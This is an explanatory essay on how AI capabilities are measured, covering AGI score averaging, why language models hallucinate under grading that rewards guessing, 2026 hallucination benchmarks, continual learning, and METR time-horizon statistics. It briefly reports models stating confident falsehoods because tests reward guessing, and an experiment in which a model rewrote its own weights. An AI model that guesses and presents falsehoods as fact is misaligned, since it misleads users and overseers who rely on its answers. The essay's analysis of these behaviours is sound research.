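Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead, because a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and replaces the ordinary average, because averaging lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another.

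Suppose a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another. The ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two scores' product, is 30%. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then inverts the result, is 18%. All three come from one formula for *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The result is the ordinary average when *p* is 1, the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as *p* approaches 0. The lower *p* is, the more a weak score counts. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. His 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.

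These figures depend heavily on how one treats a zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Substituting 1% would give about 39%.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary total would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to more than 50%. A jump in a combined score is therefore weak evidence of a threshold unless the separate abilities jump too.

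Which measure is better depends on the work. Looking after a client for a year requires long-term storage, but answering a single question doesn't. In humans, at least, the ability to form new memories can fail while other abilities remain. Some people with brain injuries lose it and can still reason and hold a conversation, although they would struggle in most jobs.

### Why models guess

Researchers call a model's plausible falsehoods "hallucinations". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace them to ordinary statistics and bad incentives. When they asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

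Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know one only if the training text contained it. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once. Statisticians use the share of things seen only once to estimate how much they have not seen, so many other birthdays are probably missing. Kalai and colleagues conclude that after this stage a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

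The proof turns a language model into a judge of truth. A model gives every sentence a probability, so one can accept the sentences above some cutoff and reject the rest. A model that rarely produced false sentences would make a good judge. But nothing can sort true birthdays from false ones without having seen them, so the model must produce some false ones. In symbols, with a test set that is half true sentences and half false ones,

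error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V*/*E* is the number of valid answers divided by the number of false ones, a ratio that is tiny for birthdays. *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text and is usually small after this stage.

The result applies to models that imitate text well. It does not make falsehoods inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state one. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance when it should, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are graded discourages this.

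A hypothetical test has 100 questions. A model can answer 60 correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. If it guesses on those 40, it will on average get 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. Without a penalty this is always positive, so guessing always beats leaving a blank. With a penalty, guessing is better only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Kalai and colleagues propose instructing the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The penalty is 1 point at 50% confidence, 3 points at 75% (their paper misprints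 this as 2) and 9 points at 90%.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It argues that adding a few honesty tests would not help much while the best-known rankings reward guessing, and that the main tests should change their scoring instead.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two other explanations. One is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The other is a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. The proof's definition apparently counts even an honest "I don't know" as a mismatch, so the result is less discouraging than it sounds.

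The same review cites evidence that larger models have usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If so, developers could make models more truthful by rewarding them for acting on those signals, without giving them a new ability. On open-ended tasks the signals may be much weaker, as the Princeton study of agents found for some models.

### Falsehoods in 2026

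Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it is the share of false answers among only the questions that a model did not get right. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten falsely would have a rate of 100%.

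In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score was 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and less than 5% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would therefore put Fable ahead, even though it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini. The two are about level if each wrong answer loses half a point, and Gemini leads if it loses a full point.

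Google's models changed greatly within a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered about 41% of all questions incorrectly. Artificial Analysis has since removed some easy questions, so the comparison is inexact, but this is unlikely to explain so large a fall. OpenAI's hallucination rate also fell, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

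By contrast, hallucination rates rose for Anthropic's models, which had the lowest rates when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test. Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, answered more often when it was uncertain, and its rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the later Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2%, up from 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6%, up from 63.6%). Its net score stayed the same because the extra right and wrong answers canceled out.

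As models learn more facts, they can become either more or less willing to guess. This fits the view that truthfulness depends largely on how developers train models to handle uncertainty, and it is hard to explain if false statements just fade as models become more intelligent.

Web search reduces false claims but does not eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test made up of conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, made false claims in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On research questions, search cut the share of bad references from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of cases in which the source did not support the claim from 83.9% to 29.5%. Models can still misreport a document they have looked up, so even truthfulness may need more than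 one fix.

### Context, notes and weights

An AI system can keep information in its context window, in notes outside the model, or in the model's own adjustable values, called weights.

The context window is the text that a model can read at once. It can hold a whole codebase, but its contents are lost when the session ends unless the surrounding software saves them. Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on very long windows a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability compensates for a missing one. They think this approach fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives some reasons: as the record of an agent's work grows, the useful parts become harder to pick out, the model responds more slowly, and its attention gets worse.

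Notes last longer because the harness stores text the agent has written and puts the relevant parts into later sessions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts this as continual learning, which it defines for agents as using experience and feedback to update the stored notes, the weights or both. By this definition, an agent can learn even if its weights never change.

Good evidence suggests that remembering past mistakes helps agents somewhat. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents received verdicts and corrections after doing their work, and kept what they learned in an external memory. An agent based on the model Mistral Large succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as one that could only look things up in a fixed collection. Experience also let agents solve 22 of 84 tasks that they had previously failed. The other 62 remained unsolved, so a record of past mistakes was not enough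 for most of the hard tasks.

Notes can also do harm. Suppose an agent repairs a program that failed on an empty list and writes a note to check the extreme cases first. Later it has to repair a program that sorts items in the wrong order, and it looks in the wrong place because it follows the note. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns of this kind of error in agents that share one memory across all tasks. It proposes that the agent decide which tasks should use each lesson, and measure how every new lesson affects other kinds of task as well.

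Knowing where a lesson applies is a large part of understanding it. If agents need a separate rule for this in every field, notes are a useful workaround. The difference between keeping notes and learning starts to matter less if agents become good at judging whether a lesson applies in unfamiliar fields.

Changing the weights is harder because each weight contributes to many things the model knows. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training on new material can suddenly overwrite old knowledge, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Human brains seem to avoid this by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and mostly apart from one another, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

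Researchers have tried to imitate this division or get around it. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists three older methods: mixing old examples into new training, limiting changes to the most important weights, and adding new capacity for new skills. It also describes Google's Nested Learning, in which some parts of a model change quickly and others slowly. Google's prototype outperformed a standard design on several language tests, but Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the results did not solve forgetting.

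A more radical approach appeared in November 2026. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and to graded practice math problems, with the usual training tools switched off. In eight sessions the model submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gains did not accumulate because each session began from the original weights. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

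Researchers at MIT had published a more dramatic result two weeks earlier. GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit that small probably released an ability the model already had rather than teaching it mathematics. Neither experiment shows the continual learning a job requires, in which a system builds on months of its own experience without losing older skills.

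Goodhart pointed out that people trust today's models partly because the weights stay fixed, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. It could become less consistent even as it became more capable, which would make it harder to leave unsupervised.

### What training on checkable problems changed

GPT-5 scored seven out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, up from zero for GPT-4. A large part of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its reasoning. The program marks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to show the model the right steps.

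*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) calls the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024, a "standard breakthrough", bigger than routine engineering but smaller than a change that reshapes the field. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose for deduction, induction, planning and working out what other people know, and the mathematics score rose from four to ten. This looks somewhat like the effect of one new component that improves many abilities. But the scores for memory storage and for avoiding false statements stayed at zero, and GPT-5 also scored zero for adapting to a rule it had to infer from feedback.

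Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the method has another limit. AI has improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop's website. Patel thinks one underrated reason is that a thousand copies of an agent can each practice on an identical copy of a program, whereas a real shop would block a thousand agents trying the same purchase. He calls tasks that allow endless practice "grindable". He also cites a shortage of good visual training data, among other reasons, and expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies of common websites.

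Longer projects are harder to practice in this way. To test models on them, Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. The models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The results are given as Elo ratings, which come from chess and in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful.

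GPT-6 Astra's Elo rating is about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it should win about 63% of comparisons between the two. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Opus 5 a rating of 1720, 146 points above Claude Fable 5, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons. These gains are substantial, but Elo ratings do not measure how often a client would accept the work. On a related test of reasoning over long professional documents, Astra met every requirement in only 31% of attempts, up from 27%.

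Even these related abilities did not all improve together. Astra's analysis on AA-Briefcase got better, but its presentation got worse. Astra also lost about 45 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations. This may be because it did less work, taking 24 turns per task compared with its predecessor's 45.

The blogger Zvi made a similar complaint about a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. That is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback was negative. Planning a long project well depends on understanding its purpose, and it seems a model can get much better at solving problems without getting better at this.

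### The case for a list

Khoja, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott treat the weaknesses as separate problems and estimate how hard each is to solve. On a test of spatial reasoning, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. On a test of remembering the layout of a space, the models' scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close such gaps.

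They also argue that some apparent failures of reasoning are really failures of visual perception. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text. On another set of puzzles, a model did much worse when the puzzles were enlarged without changing their logic. If this is right, better vision would also raise the score for reasoning, so one fairly ordinary fix would address two items on the list.

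They thought in 2025 that ordinary engineering would fix false statements too, since Claude models already made far fewer than OpenAI's. Google's and OpenAI's improvements over the next year support this view. Anthropic's models began making more false statements, which shows that improvement is not automatic, but this does not suggest that anything is missing from the models, since developers had already achieved lower rates.

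Continual learning is the exception on their list. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with no memory storage can score at most 90%, and a model that is perfect at everything else still needs more than half the storage points to pass 95%. His dates therefore depend on solving the problem he considers most uncertain.

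### The case for a shared cause

Patel suspects that several items on the list come from one weakness: models learn very inefficiently. He says they get about a millionth as much as people do out of each training example, so they need tasks they can repeat thousands of times. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case with one decision changed to see what made the difference, and the result may take months or years. A person can become good at such work after a few attempts, but on Patel's account a model can't, and the same inefficiency explains both its weakness in long, messy projects and its failure to learn on the job.

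He also gives the best reply. Each model is used in billions of sessions, so inefficient training matters less than how well the model learns within a session, which is improving. If new employees take six months to become useful, a future context window could perhaps hold six months of experience. Training on enough varied tasks might teach a model to plan and to pick up new skills wherever it is used.

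Patel doubts that this will be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that models can get worse at long contexts if they were trained only on short ones. Patel infers that skills from short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He also argues that a growing record of everything that has happened is a poor substitute for learning, because people compress their experience, which helps them see general patterns. He therefore thinks models need to update their weights with what they learn in use.

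According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Amodei has said that the problem may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* says that a solution need not change the weights, but that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long periods of use.

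Patel's explanation fits memory and long projects fairly well but fits truthfulness poorly. A model that learned perfectly from every sentence it read would still not know a birthday that appeared in none of them, and it would still score higher by guessing on a test that did not penalize errors. Better learning might help it discover which subjects it tends to get wrong, but only if someone corrected it and the grading rewarded it for not answering when unsure.

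The weaknesses could also share a cause in how developers reward models during training, rather than in a missing ability. Developers have mostly rewarded correct final answers to short, clear tasks. Such rewards encourage guessing, and they give a model little practice at interpreting vague requests or using something it learned last month. This would explain why several weaknesses persist together while mathematical ability improves quickly. If so, developers could make progress by changing what they reward, one kind of task at a time, and there would be no reason to expect a sudden jump.

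Researchers could test Patel's account by improving how an agent learns from experience in one field without changing the rest of its training. If the agent also became much better at running unfamiliar projects in other fields, that would be strong evidence for a shared cause. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* already proposes tracking such side effects, but only between kinds of programming task. It warns that lessons can spread to tasks where they do not belong, which is the opposite of what a general learning ability would produce.

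Even if Patel is right, the fix may come gradually. Agents that keep notes already learn a little on the job, as Christiano's argument about weak early versions would predict. But Patel points out that a widely used model works on millions of assignments, and that companies now discard most of what it could learn from them. A learning method only slightly better than notes might not be worth the cost and the risk that the model forgets what it already knows. One good enough to combine lessons from all those assignments could improve the model in thousands of occupations within months, even if the method had improved gradually.

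## How error rates limit the length of tasks

An agent that works alone for a week has many more chances to go wrong than one that works for an hour. If that is the only difference between long and short jobs, longer autonomous work requires only fewer errors, and it should arrive gradually as error rates fall. If long jobs also need abilities that short ones don't, reducing errors will not be enough.

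### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The simplest model treats a task as a series of *n* steps. The agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and solving for *n* gives the length at which the agent has even odds:

*n* = ln(½) / ln(*p*) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − *p*)

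If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step makes the tasks the agent can complete half the time about ten times longer.

The change looks more abrupt to someone who always tests the same task. On a task of 500 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 0.7% of the time, one at 99.9% per step succeeds 61% of the time, and one at 99.99% succeeds 95% of the time. The first improvement raises the score from almost nothing to more than half, although it cuts the error rate tenfold, just as the second does, and requires no new way of working.

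All of the model's assumptions are doubtful, because some steps are much harder than others, one mistake can make the next more likely, and a good worker notices and repairs mistakes. How much this matters depends on how agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person takes to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script, take seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading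 strategies by a factor of 30.

METR timed paid professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks and collected more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.

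The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If *t* is the length of a task, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The fit gives two numbers for each agent. The first, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the success rate is one half. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and that both had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

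A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human newcomer about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People familiar with the work can also be much faster than newcomers. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

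### The values and their limits

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured many of the models. The table gives some of its estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
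| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter, so the January values are a little too high for the newer models. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours.

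The warning reflects a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for five of those. The rest have estimated lengths, and none is longer than 30 hours. Testers need plenty of tasks on both sides of the point where an agent starts to fail in order to locate it, but the best models now succeed on most of the tasks available. For this reason, Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally.

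Estimates of a model's time horizon also depend on the type of curve fitted to its results. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently, which raises its estimate for long tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

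Human timings add more noise. According to the same analysis, about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how this uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's measurements are therefore better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of how long they are.

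Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data how the time a task takes humans converts into difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

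METR does not report a 99% horizon, the figure many employers would most want. An agent reaches 99% only on very short tasks, so METR would need a great many of them, and people are hard to time accurately on them. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate. If broken scoring programs rejected correct work on two tasks in a hundred, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

### Ord's half-life

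Without a direct measurement, the 99% horizon has to be estimated from a model of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute is the amount of work a person does in that time. This is the *p*ⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. Radioactive atoms also decay at a constant hazard rate, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

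If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate *q* is

*T* = *T*₅₀ × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5)

On Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon 1/693. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close to 0.32 given the noise in the data. Across the models, Ord's curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

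Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, each of which can sink the whole, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would have left them with a 0.4% chance. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the correct value for 6 hours.)

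In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about whether AI agents have a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at each point in a task if they haven't failed already. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, above 1 if it rises during the task, and below 1 if it falls. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that the shape parameter was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The models' shape parameter changed little as they improved over the years. Their longer time horizons came from a lower hazard rate throughout the task.

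With a shape parameter of 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into a task. Such an agent would do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than an agent with a constant hazard rate and the same 50% horizon. The table shows what three curves imply for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 |
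|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 36 seconds |

The order changes on 40-hour tasks, where the constant-hazard agent succeeds 6% of the time and the other two about 20%. A human with the same ten-hour horizon and a shape parameter of 0.37 would succeed 31% of the time.

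The 99% horizons in the last two columns of the table differ by a factor of about 12. When Hamilton's Weibull curves and METR's logistic curves are fitted to the same data, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long, for example three minutes instead of an hour. The logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the fit. He concludes that nobody knows which is right.

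### What the curve cannot show

A falling hazard rate could mean that an agent that gets through the early part of a task has understood it and will probably complete the rest. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that the rate can also fall without any such understanding, because some tasks are harder than others.

If half of all tasks, whatever their length, are easy and the other half are hard, an agent might have a 5% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. It would then fail 27.5% of one-hour tasks. When the success rates at different lengths are treated as a single curve, the hazard (the chance of failing in a given hour after succeeding until then) is 21% in the second hour and only 7% in the sixth. It falls because almost all the hard tasks have failed by then, so the remaining successes are nearly all on easy ones. On any given task, the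 agent's chance of failing is the same in every hour.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. Whenever a logistic horizon curve has a β of 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces the same curve, and so does some mixture of tasks with rising hazards. β is that low exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for most of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. Such a curve can't show that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on, however accurately METR measures it.

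Running each task more than once can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. In the imaginary example, an agent has a 57.6% chance of succeeding twice in a row at a one-hour task and the same chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. These chances are equal whenever the hazard is constant within each task, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks, because two one-hour runs then contain as many chances to fail as one two-hour run. If the hazard rises during a task, two short runs are more likely to succeed than one run of twice the length, and if it falls, they are less likely to. Testers can therefore measure how many times longer a task must be for one success to be as unlikely as two successes at the original length. A factor of 2 indicates a constant hazard, a smaller factor a rising one, and a larger factor a falling one.

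Zhao applied this to METR's published records of individual runs. For the five strongest models in the older set of data, the factor was between about 1.2 and 1.35, and a factor of 2 lay outside the margin of error for each. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in either set. In the newer data, the factor was again clearly below 2 for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, it was not clearly below 2 for any of the ten.

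The method also relies on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as that separate runs fail independently and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If long tasks are harder per minute, the factor would fall below 2 without any change in hazard during a task. Zhao's result therefore falls slightly short of establishing that hazards rise, and Hamilton's doesn't establish that they fall either. Zhao proposes settling the question by testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several points.

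### Tasks that an agent never solves

An agent's failures can be confined to certain tasks or spread at random over all of them. METR found a pattern between these two in an agent based on GPT-5, whose horizon it put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

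All six runs gave the same result on about two thirds of tasks, compared with the 3% expected if every task had been a coin toss. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found something similar across the whole data set, where a model's runs at a task all agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

The compounding model explains at most part of why agents fail at longer tasks. If an agent fails a two-hour task on every attempt, it probably lacks knowledge or a skill that the task needs, or its harness lacks a tool. Random slips are unlikely to ruin every attempt. Some of these tasks may be faulty, although METR checks for that. Reducing random slips would produce more successes on tasks that the agent solves only sometimes, but would do little for the third of tasks that it never solves.

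Progress on such tasks can be abrupt. METR compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, on the publicly available tasks that the older model had not fully mastered. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on training a small language model to chat by reinforcement learning, and from 0% to 83% on finding a formula that fits some data. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 7 hours instead of 12, so a few newly solved tasks account for a large part of its lead. Many such jumps on single tasks can add up to a smooth trend in horizons, and nothing suggests that one new general ability produced them all.

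Records of real work also fit a mixture of abilities better than a constant hazard rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks unaided. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. If the hazard rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so agents that completed 46% of the shorter tasks would complete about 21% of the longer ones, well below the estimated 35%.

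The agents also did worse on short tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply. Naam calculated from OpenAI's figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long, even after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools. A constant hazard rate that gave 46% success at three hours would put the 80% level at about 52 minutes. Success in OpenAI's data therefore depends only weakly on task length, and the kind of work seems to matter a great deal. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

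Naam points out the gap between 16 minutes and the four hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview at the same success rate, a factor of 15. Part of the gap arises because METR times people new to the code, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows it. That difference alone can account for a factor of 5 or more. Messy work probably explains much of the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on tasks with unclear feedback or missing information, even when those tasks took people no longer.

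### Experiments that vary only the length

Collections of different tasks can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, but an experiment can do so by holding difficulty fixed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and the hundredth turn was no harder than the first.

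Several models were almost perfect at the start but made mistakes later. Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even where both could do a single turn without error. This is consistent with compounding, in which a difference in error rates too small to notice on short tasks becomes a large difference in the length of task a model can complete. But accuracy on each turn also fell as the work went on, whereas the *p*ⁿ model assumes it stays constant.

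To find out why accuracy fell over long sessions, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns that the model could see. In some versions all the previous answers were correct, and in others a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made next. One plausible reason is that language models learn to continue text in the same manner, and a record full of errors resembles the work of an error-prone writer. Accuracy still fell somewhat over a long session when the record had no errors, so length itself also caused some of the decline.

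Making models larger did not remove the effect of earlier errors, but letting them reason in writing before each answer largely did. It also let them complete many more steps at once, with OpenAI's GPT-5 managing more than 1,000. A training method that developers had adopted mainly for other reasons thus largely fixed a weakness that had looked built into language models.

This effect matters most in work where mistakes can be repaired. If the first mistake ruins the task, it makes no difference that a second becomes more likely. In programming, though, an agent can usually fix a bug it introduced an hour ago, and it needs to be most careful just after a mistake. An agent that becomes less accurate at that point may never recover. Its hazard rate would also rise during a task, as Zhao's analysis suggests for the strongest models of 2025.

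Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model. Twelve of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that didn't work, compared with two of o1's. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable, but repeating failed actions had clearly become a smaller part of the problem.

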